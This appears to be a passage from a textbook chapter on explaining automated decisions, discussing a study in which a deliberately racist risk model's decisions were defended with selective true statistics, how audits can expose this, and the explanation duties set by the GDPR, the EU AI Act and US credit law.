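A dishonest decision-maker can often give true reasons instead of empty ones. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, which included whether each reoffended within two years. They built a deliberately racist model that labelled defendants high-risk or low-risk according to their race.

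Another program then looked for a way to defend each label. It could use at most two facts about the defendant, such as the current charge and the number of past convictions, but not race, age or sex. Those facts could defend a high-risk label only if past defendants who shared them had reoffended significantly more often than defendants in general, and a low-risk label only if they had reoffended significantly less often. Anyone could check these rates against the records.

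The program could defend 88 per cent of the racist model's decisions in 1,235 test cases. It could defend 91 per cent of the decisions of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that American courts have used, and 83 per cent of decisions made at random. In over 68 per cent of the cases, it could have defended either label.

True statistics can support opposite conclusions, as in the case of John Jones. Hempel's remedy was to consider all the relevant information, but the program selects one or two facts because they support a decision the model has already made. It also tries so many combinations that some will look significant by chance.

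Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can often judge whether an automated decision is justified without a complete or fully faithful explanation. We can explain the decision in terms of something like beliefs and goals, as when we say that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry. Such an explanation is often enough, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour. The defences of the racist model don't track its behaviour well. On average, only 61 per cent of the cases a defence could apply to had the label it defended. But a defendant who sees only his own case can't discover this.

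An auditor who sees every case may not be sure either, because the figure for COMPAS was only 67 per cent. Any short account of a complicated system will have exceptions, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold for telling an honest simplification from a cover-up. Letting the defences mention race gave the clearest sign. In a version that allowed up to three facts, it raised the racist model's figure from 62 to 92 per cent, but the figure for COMPAS only from 67 to 69.

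Auditors could make this comparison if they had the cases and the decisions, without any explanation from the decision-maker. Zhou and Joachims therefore recommend outside audits, much as Taylor recommends looking at outcomes. But the comparison shows that the model relies on race, so in this case studying the outcomes is a way of finding an explanation.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer as a poor credit risk.

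The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

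So a complete derivation of the output, which would satisfy Hempel, might not satisfy the Court. The Court's suggestion is closer to Woodward's theory, and to counterfactual explanations like those we gave for the lender's model. The word "actually" also matters, because a company that invented a good reason for the refusal afterwards might have justified its decision without telling the customer what the law requires.

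Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, including many about credit, jobs and education. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like Buijsman's proposal, Article 86 doesn't seem to require an explanation of the model's internal workings.

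The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. But according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments have postponed the duties concerning high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date is for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Since the right depends on a system being high-risk, it is unclear how much people can use it before then.

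In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle people to the specific, principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation allows lenders to find the reasons by comparing the applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal, just as different baselines produce different Shapley values.

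The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that this duty still applies when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a move away from regulating by guidance. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it remains in force whatever weight the guidance on algorithms now carries.

The American rules require an explanation even if the explanation makes the decision look arbitrary. According to the commentary, a lender that refused someone because of the age of her car must tell her so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to say how or why the car's age counted against her. It therefore doesn't have to justify its decision, but the applicant at least knows which reason to challenge.
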